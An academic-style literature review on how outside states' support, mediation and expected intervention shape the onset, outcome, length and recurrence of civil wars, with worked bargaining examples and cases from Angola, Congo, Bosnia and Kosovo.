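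The Council was less likely to authorise peacekeepers when it favoured one side, and wars with peacekeepers were more likely to end. Including peacekeeping in the model reduced the estimated effect of taking sides. Neutrality may therefore matter partly because both sides will accept an impartial force, which fits the earlier work on deployments. But the Council may send troops mainly where both sides already want them, and it can condemn both sides without having influence over either.

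### Why a biased mediator may be believed

The political scientist Andrew Kydd (2003) used a formal model to make the case against neutral mediators. He argued that a mediator who wants peace on any terms has a reason to mislead, because telling each side that the other is determined to fight encourages concessions. Neither side therefore has reason to believe the mediator. A mediator who favours the government will tell it to concede only if the rebels really are determined to fight, so the government has reason to believe the warning.

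In the earlier example of weak and strong rebels, the government could keep 0.68 by making the safe offer of 0.32. It did better on average with the low offer of 0.12, which carried a one-in-three risk of war and gave it 0.88 if the rebels were weak and 0.52 if they were strong.

A mediator might have its own intelligence that is right nine times out of ten, whether it reports that the rebels are weak or strong. If the mediator believes they are weak, the low offer is worth 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.52 = 0.84 to the government. If it believes they are strong, the low offer is worth 0.56. A mediator who shares the government's interests will therefore recommend the low offer when it believes the rebels are weak and the high offer when it believes they are strong. The government can follow this advice, which lowers the risk of war from 33 percent to about 7 percent.

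A mediator who cares only about peace would always recommend the high offer, because the low one always carries some risk of war. The government knows this, so it ignores the recommendation. A mediator biased toward the government can also value peace and still be credible. In this example, a mediator who cared about the government's share as much as the government did could value peace at up to 1.6 times the whole stake and have no reason to lie.

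Kydd explains why a mediator friendly to the government can persuade the government to make concessions, not why biased mediators are better in general. The same mediator would have trouble persuading the rebels to make concessions, because they would suspect it of exaggerating the government's strength. Its loyalty to the government would also not help if it had poor intelligence.

Concern for reputation can give neutral mediators a reason to be honest. Kathman and Shannon point out that a mediator caught passing on false information damages its credibility in later conflicts. In the example, a neutral mediator who believes the rebels are weak could lower the risk of war only from 10 percent to zero by lying. An organisation that expects to mediate for decades might prefer to protect its reputation, while a government mediating only once would have less reason to.

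Pan summarises three other defences of bias. Savun (2008) argues that outsiders with interests in a conflict are more committed to influencing how it ends. Svensson (2009) stresses that biased outsiders can use their ties to the side they support to press it for concessions. Favretto (2009) argues that strong bias signals to the other side that the outsider is ready to enforce a settlement militarily. Favretto's argument is about coercion more than mediation, and a threat that fails to produce a settlement could draw the outsider into the war.

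The main objection to biased mediators is that the parties must first accept them. Gent and Shannon (2011) found that biased third parties tend to be confined to modest roles such as good offices (providing a channel or a venue for talks). Disputants give an outsider power over the outcome, as in binding arbitration, only if they regard it as impartial. A biased mediator might therefore be well placed to extract a concession from the side it favors but have difficulty supervising both sides' disarmament.

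### What "neutral" has to mean

These findings are consistent only if neutrality means an outsider's effect on the war, rather than its sympathies or whether it treats both sides alike. An outsider that sends both armies the same number of rifles treats them equally but helps both keep fighting. A mediator who prefers a government victory but supplies no arms and asks the government to make concessions can shorten the war. To be neutral in this sense, an outsider must not make it easier for either side to keep fighting, and it must hold both sides to the same terms once they reach a deal.

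This definition would change how researchers classify some of the evidence. A peacekeeping mission that condemns every ceasefire violation is neutral even if the rebels commit all of them, but Pan's scoring would count it as leaning towards the government. A mediator's sympathies would matter mainly because they affect whose concessions it can obtain and how much authority the parties will give it.

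A state can also mediate in a civil war while backing one side. Mehrl (2020) lists the 2018 Astana talks on Syria among recent attempts at mediation. Their sponsors were Russia and Iran, which were fighting for the Syrian government, and Turkey, which was supporting its opponents. A study that records only the talks or only the weapons would miss one of these states' two roles. To estimate the effect of their diplomacy, researchers would need to record both the talks and the weapons for the same months.

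## Statistical studies of who wins and which wars end in a settlement

Studies that measure only how long civil wars last cannot show whether foreign help affects who wins, because they count a government victory, a rebel victory and a settlement as the same event. Researchers who separate the three endings mostly agree that help for rebels makes a rebel victory more likely. They disagree about whether help for governments makes a government victory more likely, and about which kinds of help prolong wars.

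### A separate hazard for each ending

Competing-risks analysis estimates the hazard of each ending separately. To estimate the hazard of a rebel victory, a researcher counts only the wars that rebels won as having ended. Wars that ended another way leave the data on the date they ended, just as ongoing wars do when the data stop. The researcher then repeats this for the other two endings. Foreign support has a separate coefficient for each ending, so it can raise one hazard while lowering another.

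The figures below are invented.

| | No support | Support for the rebels | Support for the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of government victory | 4% | 3% | 8% |
| Yearly chance of rebel victory | 3% | 6% | 2% |
| Yearly chance of settlement | 6% | 3% | 3% |
| Yearly chance of any ending | 13% | 12% | 13% |
| Average length in years | 7.7 | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Wars the government wins | 31% | 25% | 62% |
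| Wars the rebels win | 23% | 50% | 15% |
| Wars that end in a settlement | 46% | 25% | 23% |

In this example, support for the rebels lengthens the average war by about eight months, an effect that a study of one or two hundred wars would be very unlikely to detect. Support for the government doesn't change the average length. A study of duration would therefore find that foreign support makes no difference, even though it decides who wins in many wars and roughly halves the share that end in a settlement.

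In these studies, "time to victory" is the average time a side would take to win if the war could end no other way. Rebels in the first column would need 33 years (1 divided by 0.03), and supported rebels would need 17. But another ending usually comes first. If the yearly chance of each ending is constant, the wars that rebels win last as long on average as wars that end in other ways, which is 7.7 years without support and 8.3 years with it. Supported rebels therefore win more often, but they do not win sooner.

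Intervention can lengthen the time to settlement and still raise the share of wars that end in one. If backers on both sides cut the yearly chance of victory to 1 percent for each side and the yearly chance of a settlement to 3 percent, settlements take twice as long. But they end 60 percent of the wars instead of 46 percent, because the chance of victory has fallen even more.

In a 2019 article on types of rebel support in the journal *Civil Wars*, the political scientist Jordan Roberts decided against the method because he thought it unsafe to assume that the chance of a rebel victory is independent of the chance of a rebel defeat. Settlements raise a similar difficulty. A government that expects to lose has a strong reason to make a deal, so some settlements end wars that the rebels were about to win, and the method treats those wars as if they were ordinary ones. This undermines claims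 about what would have happened if one ending had been impossible, such as the 33-year figure above. It matters less for the yearly chances, which still describe how wars ended.

### Victory sooner, settlement later

Balch-Lindsay, Enterline and Joyce (2008), in *Third-Party Intervention and the Civil War Process*, used a competing risks model to study civil wars between 1816 and 1997. They found that outside support for either the government or the opposition shortens the time until that side wins, and that intervention on both sides lengthens the time until a negotiated settlement.

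That phrase could mean that support for either side delays a settlement, or that support for both sides at once does. Han and Keskin read it the second way. In their summary, several outside states have to agree before a settlement can hold, so balanced intervention makes stalemate the most likely result. That reading would also fit Balch-Lindsay and Enterline's 2000 article, which linked evenly balanced interventions to very long wars.

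Support for one side could bring a settlement closer or delay it. During peace talks in 1989, Jonas Savimbi, who led the UNITA rebels in Angola, credited American support for the government's willingness to talk and said that "you don't negotiate with weak people" (quoted in Ogutcu-Fu's *State Intervention, External Spoilers, and the Durability of Peace Agreements*, a study of what backers do after a war). In the bargaining example, too, stronger rebels can expect a better offer. But the 1989 talks failed, and the war went on until 2002. A government that expects the support to stop has a reason to wait, and rebels who expect more of it have a reason to raise their demands.

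Balch-Lindsay and colleagues studied a long period, which gives them more wars of each kind, but the period ends soon after the Cold War. Their estimates about settlement therefore come mostly from years before the United Nations existed or when Cold War vetoes limited its role.

### Help for rebels and help for governments

Other studies have found that intervention for rebels makes a rebel victory more likely, but have found little sign that intervention for governments helps them win, according to the summary of earlier research in Sullivan and Karreth's *The conditional impact of military intervention on internal armed conflict outcomes* (2015). Stephen Gent's *Going in When It Counts* (2008) is part of this research. Sakstrup's *Third-Party Involvement in Civil War* (2019) cites Gent together with Balch-Lindsay and colleagues for the general claim that support helps the supported side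 win. That summary does not separate support for governments from support for rebels, which is where the two sets of findings disagree.

Interveners' choices about whom to support could produce the asymmetry even if support helped both sides equally. Gent argued that outside states back only rebels with a credible chance of winning, and they may well rescue governments mainly when those governments are in trouble. Suppose support always adds 15 percentage points to a side's chance of victory. If governments that fight alone win 60 percent of their wars, and those that receive help would have won 45 percent without it, both groups win 60 percent and support appears to have no effect. If rebels who fight alone win 15 percent of their wars, and those who attract a backer would have won 25 percent without one, the backed rebels win 40 percent and support appears to add 25 points instead of 15.

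Sullivan and Karreth's explanation is that foreign troops and aircraft mainly add conventional fighting capacity, the ability to win open battles and to take and hold ground. Most rebels are short of this capacity. A government fighting guerrillas usually has plenty of it, but struggles to find fighters who hide among civilians, and more tanks do not solve that problem. Foreign forces should therefore help a government only when the rebels can fight its army on equal terms.

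Sullivan and Karreth's analysis of conflicts from 1945 to 2010 supports this. Direct intervention for rebels had large effects on how wars ended, and this result held across their tests. Intervention for governments raised their odds of a favourable outcome only where the rebels' fighting capacity at least matched the state's. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the selection argument, which is that intervention appears not to help governments only because they receive it against strong rebels. If that were so, the effect should be hardest to see in wars against strong rebels, but that is where Sullivan and Karreth found it.

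The 1997 war in Congo-Brazzaville shows that direct foreign help can enable rebels to win quickly. Angola backed Denis Sassou-Nguesso's forces, while President Pascal Lissouba relied on France and several states in the region. According to Han and Keskin, the war was decided within months once the foreign patrons became directly involved. Sassou-Nguesso won and took the presidency.

Foreign support partly determines how strong rebels are, which complicates dividing wars by rebel strength. *The Provision and Impact of External Military Support to Combatants* (2015), a doctoral dissertation, reports that support strongly affects rebels' ability to build large, capable forces and protect them from the army, though the effect depends on the type of support. Many of the rebels who could match a state's army may have been able to because they had a foreign backer. In those wars, help for the government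 would be a response to help for the rebels, and Sullivan and Karreth's result would partly describe what happens when a second backer joins.

Roberts measured rebel strength without counting outside help, which avoids this problem. He found almost no correlation between a group being weak and receiving weapons or troops in the same year. This seems to conflict with Gent's argument that outsiders choose rebels who can win. Both could still be right, because Roberts's measure of support consists mostly of weapons deliveries, and states may be far more careful about where they send their own soldiers.

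Benjamin Jones's *Altering Capabilities or Imposing Costs?* (2017) is about the intervener's strategy, including whether it fights directly or works through the side it supports. Sakstrup lists it among the studies in which support makes victory more likely. The two strategies in its title have different effects in the bargaining example, where the rebels have a 0.2 chance of winning and a deal must give them between 0.12 and 0.28. If a backer sends troops that raise the rebels' chance to 0.4, the range moves to between 0.32 and 0.48 without widening. If it instead bombs power stations far from the front, doubling the government's cost of fighting from 0.08 to 0.16 without changing the rebels' chance, the range widens to between 0.12 and 0.36, which leaves more room for a settlement. Studies that count both as military intervention for rebels would mix these effects.

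Rebels' chances may also depend on who trains them. *Teaching from experience* (2020), which covers all conflicts within states from 1975 to 2010, reports that rebels did better if their instructors had themselves won as rebels. Groups with no foreign training did worse, as did groups whose sponsors had never fought a civil war. Such training passes on skill more than firepower, so a lack of heavy weapons is probably not the only thing that keeps rebels from winning.

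All these results depend on a small number of rebel victories. Estimates of the share of civil wars since 1945 that rebels won range from about 10 percent to a third, depending on what counts as a rebel victory. Roberts counted only six rebel victories since the end of the Cold War. He thought these were too few to analyse separately, so he combined rebel and government victories into a single category of decisive outcomes. Any study that divides rebel victories further, by type of support or by the backer's strategy, may be based on a handful of wars.

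### Money, weapons and troops

Sawyer, Cunningham and Reed (2017), in *The Role of External Support in Civil War Termination*, studied what kind of help is given rather than who receives it. In their formal model, a government does not know how much foreign support will strengthen the rebels. It is most uncertain about fungible support, meaning resources, above all money, that rebels can put to many uses. The government is the side that keeps fighting, because it cannot tell how much it needs to concede.

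The earlier example of weak and strong rebels illustrates this. If a neighbouring state sends the rebels a brigade that the government can see, everyone knows that the rebels' chance of winning has risen from 0.2 to 0.4. The government offers them 0.32 and there is peace. If the neighbour sends cash instead, the government thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the rebels have turned it into an effective army, and that otherwise commanders have spent it on salaries and bribes. Offering 0.32 would leave the government 0.68 for certain. Offering 0.12 is worth an average of 0.75 × 0.88 + 0.25 × 0.52, or 0.79, so the government makes the low offer, which leads to war one time in four. The cash adds less to the rebels' expected strength than the brigade does, but it carries a greater risk of war.

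As the model predicted, wars in which rebels received highly fungible support were less likely to end. Peace Science Digest's *External Support and Civil War Termination*, a summary of the article, reports that wars were less than half as likely to end if rebels had financial support than if they had other kinds, and that this result held in all three statistical approaches. If wars otherwise had a 12 percent chance of ending each year, that ratio would lower the chance to below 6 percent and lengthen the average war from about 8 years to more than 16.

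The summary also reports that foreign troops on the rebels' side were associated with shorter wars and foreign troops on the government's side with longer ones. The first result matches what Collier and colleagues found. The second is hard to reconcile with Balch-Lindsay and colleagues' finding that outside help for a government brings its victory sooner, unless that help also delays settlements by more than it speeds up victories. It fits Sullivan and Karreth's work better, since troops who cannot find guerrillas may keep a government in power without defeating the rebels.

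The main disagreement is over how to classify weapons. Sawyer and colleagues group them with money as highly fungible support, while Peace Science Digest groups them with troops as direct military help, which it contrasts with fungible support. Roberts sorts support by its purpose. He uses "targeting support" for help that lets rebels attack the state's vital interests, weapons in particular, and "resistance support" for help that lets them survive repression, such as a refuge that a neighbour deliberately provides. He found that targeting support went with shorter conflicts if the rebels were already strong, and with a higher chance that one side would win outright. Resistance support went with longer conflicts.

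Roberts therefore reaches the opposite conclusion from Sawyer's team about sending rifles to a strong rebel group. Part of the difference may come from pooling weak and strong groups, which could lead a study to find that weapons prolong wars overall. Roberts expects no clear effect when a weak group receives weapons, because the result depends on how many it gets. The kind of weapon probably matters as well. Rebels can sell rifles or hand them out to win followers, but few would have a use for anti-aircraft missiles other than shooting at aircraft. Because Roberts combined government and rebel victories, his finding about decisive outcomes doesn't show that weapons help rebels win. Some groups may attack too early because they have new weapons, and lose.

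Siegel (2018), in *How Rebels' Goals Affect the Provision and Impact of Military Support*, argues that rebels' aims influence which states support them, what type of support they receive and how each type affects the length of the war. A foreign brigade might quickly secure a border region for separatists but keep a war for the capital going for years. If foreign troops mostly support rebels with one kind of aim, the estimated average effect of troops will partly reflect that aim.

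### Whether the fighting returns

Support that ends a war sooner does less good if the war starts again. According to Fearon and Laitin, Barbara Walter argued in 2002 that civil wars almost never end in a settlement without strong security guarantees from outsiders, and Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis found in 2006 that peace breaks down sooner without complex peacekeeping operations. Karlén's *The legacy of foreign patrons* (2017) noted that, apart from research on outsiders who guard a peace, work on renewed fighting had mostly looked at domestic causes. It examined the outside states that had taken part in the war. Sakstrup cites Karlén and a separate 2017 study by Kim as finding that foreign involvement raises the risk that a conflict will return.

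Support can affect the risk that fighting returns both by changing how the war ends and by leaving ties between rebels and their backers. If fighting returned within five years after 20 percent of victories and 40 percent of settlements in the first two columns of the invented table, it would return after 29 percent of wars without support and 25 percent of wars with support for the rebels, because more of the supported wars end in victory. If former rebels are quicker to take up arms when they expect their backer to help again, this would work against the reduction. A study that compares only wars with the same kind of ending would detect the effect of these ties but miss the effect of support on how wars end.

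The Congo wars show that a victory won with foreign help can be fragile. Rwanda and Uganda backed the rebellion that brought Laurent-Désiré Kabila to power in May 1997. Kabila then dismissed the foreign forces, most of them Rwandan. By August 1998 a new war had begun. Rwanda and Uganda supported rebels against him, while Angola, Zimbabwe, Namibia and Chad fought on his side. Sakstrup estimates that the two wars killed about 80,000 people directly and several million more through the collapse of health care, food supply and livelihoods.

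In *We Didn't Start the Fire*, an undergraduate paper written before his article, Roberts argued that a war can resume only if an opposition group is able to challenge the state and at least one such group expects to gain more from war than from peace. Foreign sponsors can bring about both conditions. Using Cox models, he found that offensive support shortened peace and defensive support lengthened it. Together with his later article, this suggests that the same kind of support may have opposite effects during a war and after it. A refuge abroad can prolong a war by letting rebels survive, but once the war ends it may make them less anxious to strike first. The comparison is loose because the two papers classify support somewhat differently. Support during a shaky peace also goes to places where somebody expects fighting, so some of the link between offensive support and renewed war may come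 from sponsors arming allies who had already decided to fight.

Ogutcu-Fu studied only civil wars that had reached a peace agreement, using agreements signed between 1985 and 2004. In 67 percent of the states that fought them, more than one foreign state had intervened during the war. Ogutcu-Fu argues that an agreement reflects the relative strength of the two sides when they sign it, and that a foreign backer who dislikes the terms can change that balance afterwards. In the bargaining example, rebels with a 0.2 chance of winning accept a 0.2 share. If their old backer then offers enough arms to raise their chance to 0.35, they can expect 0.27 from a new war and have reason to break the agreement. A satisfied backer can give both sides a reason to keep it, for example by making reconstruction aid depend on their compliance.

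Backers seldom announce whether they are satisfied with an agreement, so Ogutcu-Fu inferred it from their economic and political relations with the country afterwards. Agreements lasted longer where these relations improved, and broke down sooner where one backer's relations improved while another's got worse. But this pattern could appear even if backers had no influence on whether peace lasted, because trade and diplomacy tend to pick up while a peace is holding, and companies and embassies pull back when they expect it to fail.

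Ogutcu-Fu's main illustration is the contrast between Angola and Mozambique. In Mozambique, the first agreement between the government and the RENAMO rebels ended the violence in 1992, with broad support from the powers that had intervened. In Angola, UNITA and the United States both expected UNITA to win the 1992 election, and the war resumed after it lost. Peace came only with the 2002 Luena Memorandum, which the United States supported. The 2002 peace has another explanation, however. Government troops had killed UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, a few weeks before the signing, and UNITA was by then close to military collapse.

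## Support that is expected but has not yet arrived

Foreign support can change a conflict before any of it arrives. Rebels who expect a neighbouring army to help them may refuse terms they would otherwise accept, and a government that expects the army to help the rebels may offer more to avoid a war. Some scholars think these two responses largely cancel out. Others have found that hostile statements from abroad help start civil wars, that hope of foreign help prolongs them, and that promises to protect civilians can encourage uprisings in which many civilians die.

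### The bargaining range when support is uncertain

In the two-party example, the rebels have a 0.2 chance of winning, each side loses 0.08 of the stake by fighting, and both sides would rather accept any deal that gives the rebels between 0.12 and 0.28 of the stake than fight. Suppose a foreign state may join the war on the rebels' side, which would raise their chance of winning to 0.5. If both sides think it is as likely to join as to stay out, they both put the rebels' chance at 0.35. The range moves to between 0.27 and 0.43, so the government has to give up more, but the range is still 0.16 wide.

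If both sides agree on how likely outside support is to arrive, that likelihood does not change the width of the range of settlements they both prefer to fighting. Suppose the rebels' chance of winning is *p* without support and *p* + *s* with it, and support arrives with probability *q*. If the losses from fighting are *c* for the rebels and *k* for the government, the range runs from *p* + *qs* − *c* to *p* + *qs* + *k*. Its width is *c* + *k*, whatever the values of *q* and *s*.

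If the backer is also certain to cover three quarters of the rebels' war costs, whether or not it joins the fighting, those costs drop from 0.08 to 0.02 and the range shrinks to between 0.33 and 0.43. If it pays only when it joins, the range is 0.30 to 0.43. A deal is still possible in both cases, but a smaller mistake by either side can prevent it.

Disagreement about how likely support is makes a settlement even harder to reach. Rebels who think support is 90 percent likely put their chance of winning at 0.47 and demand at least 0.39. A government that thinks support is 10 percent likely puts the rebels' chance at 0.23 and offers at most 0.31, so no deal is acceptable to both sides. In this example, bargaining fails once the rebels' estimate of the likelihood is more than about 53 percentage points above the government's. If the backer is certain to cover three quarters of the rebels' costs,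 a gap of about 33 points is enough. If the government thinks support is more likely than the rebels do, the range of deals both sides would accept widens.

Even when both sides agree on how likely foreign support is, they may go to war if they know that likelihood will soon change. Suppose support is 90 percent likely this year, but the foreign state will lose interest next year. The rebels can expect 0.39 from fighting now. After the foreign state loses interest, the government has no reason to leave them more than 0.28, whatever it signed. The rebels therefore fight while support is still likely. If support were only 50 percent likely this year, they could expect 0.27 from fighting, slightly less than 0.28, so a deal could just hold.

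### Better terms instead of more wars

Weak ethnic groups rebel about as often as strong ones, which is surprising if groups rebel when they have a good chance of winning. Cetinyan's *Ethnic Bargaining in the Shadow of Third-Party Intervention* (2002) explains this with a bargaining model in which the state, the group and the outside power all act strategically. In the model, a state gives better treatment to a group that is strong or has a strong ally abroad, to avoid a war. The group's power, including its access to foreign help, should therefore affect how the state treats it but not how likely it is to rebel.

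Cetinyan's model also predicts no correlation between how badly a state treats a group and how much outside intervention the group receives, because a state that expects foreigners to help the group has a reason to treat it better beforehand.

Cetinyan reported support for the model in data from Minorities at Risk, a project that tracks disadvantaged ethnic groups around the world. The prediction about rebellion is hard to test because rebellion is rare, so a real effect could easily go undetected. Kuperman (2008), in *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention*, cites a count by Ted Gurr, who led the project, of 268 disadvantaged groups in 1995, only 22 of which were fighting at or above the level of an intermediate guerrilla war. If half of the 268 had friends abroad, and this made them almost one and a half times as likely to rebel, about 13 of the 22 rebellions would involve groups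 with foreign friends and 9 would involve groups without them, a gap that often arises by chance. The prediction about treatment is easier to test because every group receives some treatment from its government.

The model's main result also depends on the state and the group having similar expectations of foreign help. Later studies looked for situations in which their expectations might differ.

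### Cheap words and costly acts

Thyne (2006), in *Cheap Signals with Costly Consequences*, distinguished between costly and cheap foreign signals. Costly signals, such as sanctions, troop mobilisations, alliances and trade ties, should not cause wars, because both the government and the opposition can take them seriously and adjust their demands. Cheap signals, such as a hostile speech, commit the sender to very little, and one side may read too much into them and demand more than the other will give. In the bargaining example, both sides might put the likelihood of support at 60 percent after a mobilisation on the border, but after a speech the rebels might put it at 90 percent and the government at 10 percent.

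An earlier version of the study, Thyne's *Good neighbors, bad neighbors, and domestic disputes* (2005), gives a line from George W. Bush's State of the Union address that year as an example of a cheap signal. Bush told the Iranian people, "As you stand for your own liberty, America stands with you." An Iranian dissident could take that as a promise of help, while the government could dismiss it as rhetoric.

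In his 2006 article, Thyne found that cheap signals hostile to the government made civil war more likely, cheap signals supporting it made war less likely, and costly signals had no effect. He measured cheap signals with events data, which are lists of newsworthy dealings between states that coders have scored for hostility or friendliness.

In a 2005 paper, Thyne combined two archives of events between states from 1948 to 1992 on a scale from −10 for the most hostile acts to +8.3 for the most cooperative. He averaged each state's scores toward a country over the year, so if the United States directed two events at Cuba, one scored −2 and one +4, the American score was +1. He then averaged the scores of all neighbours and major powers to get one number per country and year. He added this number to two existing statistical models of how civil wars start, with 89 and 67 outbreaks in those years.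 In both models, friendlier treatment from abroad was associated with a lower risk of civil war the next year.

Averaging scores this way loses information. A country with a neighbour at −4 and a great power at +4 scores zero, the same as a country that everyone ignores, though it may be much closer to a war with foreign backers on both sides. The 2005 scale also included military acts, so it did not measure verbal signals alone. And a neighbour may turn hostile because it expects a rebellion or is already secretly arming the rebels, and a one-year lag cannot rule out either possibility.

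The 2005 paper also had a different theory. It treated rebellion as a choice by the rebels alone, who fight if they expect to gain from it, and took their chance of victory from a formula by the economist Herschel Grossman:

*P* = 1 − 1/(1 + *θI*/*S*)

Here *I* is the time people spend on the insurgency, *S* is the time they spend serving as soldiers for the government, and *θ* is how effective insurgents are compared with soldiers. Foreign support can raise *θ*. If *I*/*S* is 0.25 and *θ* is 1, the insurgents win with probability 0.2, and a backer would have to quadruple *θ* to raise that probability to 0.5.

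The government makes no offers in this theory, so anything that raises *θ* makes war more likely. Thyne therefore expected military disputes with other states to raise the risk of civil war and trade with them to lower it, but neither had a significant effect. The 2006 argument, in which the government can adjust its offer, predicts that costly signals such as trade will have no effect. Thyne already had the trade result when he published that prediction, so the result is weaker evidence for the 2006 argument than a successful forecast would be.

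It is less clear why support that requires little of the outside state should prevent wars when it goes to the government, because such signals can also mislead. A government that is too confident of foreign help may offer the rebels too little. In the bargaining example, this does little harm, because weak rebels have little left to lose. Suppose help would cut the rebels' chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.05. Even if the government is certain that help will come and the rebels are certain that it won't, the government will offer up to 0.13 and the rebels will accept 0.12, so they can still reach a deal. If the rebels think help is more than 80 percent likely, they expect to lose by fighting and will accept almost any terms. Stronger rebels have more to lose, so a misleading signal could still cause a war with them.

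### Hoping for help from the government's enemies

Expected support may also prolong a war. In *Expectations, rivalries, and civil war duration*, Seden Akcinaroglu and Elizabeth Radziszewski argue that a government's foreign rival can have this effect without sending anything. Rebels who hope for the rival's troops or money keep fighting rather than settle, at least until their own resources run out.

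Using the predicted probability of rival intervention to measure what rebels expected assumes that their commanders' own estimates of the odds were close to the statistical model's.

The finding that expected intervention prolongs wars most in transparent societies is hard to reconcile with the idea that wars continue because the two sides disagree about their chances of winning. In an open society, the government and the rebels can read the same news about a rival state's intentions, so their estimates should be closer together. Openness may instead help rebels recognise a real chance of help. A government that recognises the same chance should improve its offer, but rebels may not trust it to honour that offer once the rival loses interest. Expected help could then prolong a war even if both sides agree on how likely it is.

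To separate the effect of expecting support from the effect of receiving it, a study has to hold actual aid constant, for example by looking only at wars the rival stayed out of and comparing those where expectations of support were high with those where they were low.

### Governments that expect protection

Expected support for the government can instead lower the risk of war. Cunningham (2016), in *Preventing Civil War*, argues that dissidents do not start a civil war if they expect outside help for the government to be so overwhelming that the dissidents would have almost no chance of winning. The government then feels safe from its own population and becomes more repressive, and people, who now have more grievances, turn to other forms of dissent.

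To test this, Cunningham compared states by how hierarchical their relationships with stronger states were, meaning how much authority they accepted from them, on the reasoning that a dominant power is likely to rescue a government under its protection. States in more hierarchical relationships had fewer civil wars, but more repression and more dissent of other kinds.

The rise in repression fits Cetinyan's argument, since a government that expects help can treat its opponents worse. The fall in civil wars seems to contradict it, because expected help was supposed to change the terms of a settlement but not the risk of war. The example of weak and strong rebels shows how both results can be right. Without foreign help, the government does not know whether the rebels' chance of winning is 0.2 or 0.4, and it risks a war by making a low offer. If protection from abroad would cut those chances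 to 0.05 and 0.07, neither kind of rebel would gain from a war that costs them 0.08, so the government's uncertainty about their strength would no longer create a risk of war. Help that cut the chances only to 0.1 and 0.3 would leave some risk.

Hierarchy is an indirect measure of expected rescue. A dominant power may also give its partners money, training and weapons in peacetime, which could prevent rebellions even if nobody expected it to intervene. It may also prefer partners that are already stable, although that would not explain why they are more repressive. Cunningham's three predictions together are stronger evidence than a lower number of civil wars alone, because it is harder to find another explanation for all three.

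### Moral hazard in Bosnia and Kosovo

In economics, moral hazard means that protection against a risk makes people more willing to take it, as when drivers with theft insurance park in less secure places. Kuperman applied the idea to humanitarian intervention, which he defined as any international action taken mainly to protect civilians from their own state. Such action ranges from public condemnation to sending troops without the state's consent.

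Kuperman cites counts by other scholars to argue that most genocide and ethnic cleansing is retaliation against a group whose members have challenged the state. In one count, the victims' group had done so in at least 30 of 44 episodes between 1943 and 1988. If foreign states are known for protecting civilians, rebellion becomes less dangerous and more likely to succeed, so some groups will take the risk. Leaders may also provoke attacks on their own people to bring about intervention. When help arrives late or is too weak, these choices lead to killing that would not otherwise have happened.

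A threat of massive retaliation should deter a weak group from rebelling. Kuperman listed five possible reasons why it might fail:

- The group does not believe the threat.
- It expects to become a victim whether it rebels or not.
- It expects to win alone at a tolerable cost.
- It expects humanitarian intervention to let it win at a tolerable cost.
- It does not act strategically at all.

He tested these explanations on two rebellions in the former Yugoslavia, interviewing at least a dozen leaders from each group and checking their accounts against press reports and interviews with their political opponents.

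Kuperman argues that Bosnia's Muslim leadership turned down two chances to avoid a war. In July 1991, after Slovenia and Croatia declared independence, President Alija Izetbegović agreed that Bosnia would stay in what remained of Yugoslavia, but the leadership renounced the agreement within days. In early 1992, the European Community proposed dividing Bosnia into ethnic cantons before independence. Muslim cantons would have covered 44 percent of the territory, equal to the Muslim share of the population. The leaders accepted the plan at least twice and then withdrew. After Bosnia declared independence, Serb forces took about 70 percent of the republic, and about 100,000 people died in three and a half years of war. The 1995 Dayton Accords divided Bosnia similarly to the 1992 plan.

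The leaders knew that Serb forces would attack and that their own militia could not stop them, but all the officials Kuperman interviewed said they had believed that international recognition would bring intervention. This belief also helps to explain when they seceded. They did not secede in 1991, when the war in Croatia had stretched Serb forces thin, because foreign governments were not yet ready to recognise Bosnia. They declared independence in March 1992, before their military preparations were complete, because they feared that the offer of recognition might lapse. Their decision resembles that of the rebels in the bargaining example, who fight while foreign interest lasts.

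Kuperman describes American recognition of Bosnia as a bluff meant to deter the Serbs. It was close to what Thyne calls a "cheap signal". Izetbegović's side took it as a commitment, and the Serb side attacked anyway. The Muslim leadership reconsidered the plan to divide Bosnia into cantons during the first year of the war, once it was clear that no decisive help was coming.

The Bosnian evidence is weaker on what would have happened without hope of intervention. Most of the leaders told Kuperman they would still have seceded, but only after acquiring more weapons and more international support. One faction also rejected the cantons because it feared they would be a first step towards ethnic cleansing and a partition between Serbia and Croatia. That fear is a commitment problem and does not depend on expecting foreign help. Kuperman argues that the decisive faction was a larger one that thought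 it could win a unified Bosnia through war.

Kosovo's Albanians had stronger grievances than Bosnia's Muslims. Serbia had revoked the province's autonomy in 1989 and removed Albanians from most government jobs. Even so, they relied on non-violent resistance for most of a decade under Ibrahim Rugova, who warned that an uprising would end in a massacre. In late 1997 and early 1998, the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA) launched a full rebellion. Kuperman takes the delay as evidence that grievance alone does not explain the decision to fight.

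Leaders of the Kosovo Liberation Army said they did not expect to defeat Serb forces themselves and knew those forces would retaliate against civilians. They hoped to draw in the West. According to Dugi Gorani, an Albanian negotiator, "the more civilians were killed, the chances of international intervention became bigger". NATO began bombing Yugoslavia in March 1999. Serb and Yugoslav forces then expelled about 850,000 Albanians and killed about ten thousand people before Belgrade gave in, eleven weeks after the bombing began.

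Expected intervention cannot fully explain the timing of the rebellion. The United States had threatened to intervene in Kosovo as early as December 1992, but the full rebellion came five years later. One of Rugova's allies said that the tone of Western warnings became more serious in 1996 and 1997, but large numbers of weapons also became available from neighbouring Albania in 1997. Kuperman thinks the weapons mattered because they let the KLA carry out its plan to attract intervention. Since the two changes came close together, the case cannot show how much each contributed.

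Rugova also hoped for foreign support, but he believed it depended on staying peaceful. The two Albanian factions disagreed about what would trigger intervention. Expected help could therefore discourage violence if outsiders were known to reward restraint. According to Kuperman, however, Western governments paid little attention to Kosovo during the years of non-violence and much more once the shooting began.

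### Objections to the moral hazard argument

Critics of the moral hazard argument have disputed the concept, the evidence and the policy conclusion. *Gambling on Humanitarian Intervention* (Crawford and Kuperman 2006) collects several of these objections, including Robert Rauchhaus's chapter "Conflict Management and the Misapplication of Moral Hazard Theory". In economics, moral hazard usually depends on hidden behaviour. For example, an insurer cannot see whether a driver locks the car, so it cannot refuse to pay a careless one. Foreign governments, however, can usually see an armed uprising, and in principle they can refuse to help rebels who started the fighting.

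This objection is weaker in cases of deliberate provocation. After a confused exchange of fire in a village, outsiders may not know who shot first. Even if they know the rebels did, they may not be willing to punish them by letting civilians die. Outsiders then cannot credibly refuse to help, which differs from the usual insurance problem but would encourage rebels in the same way.

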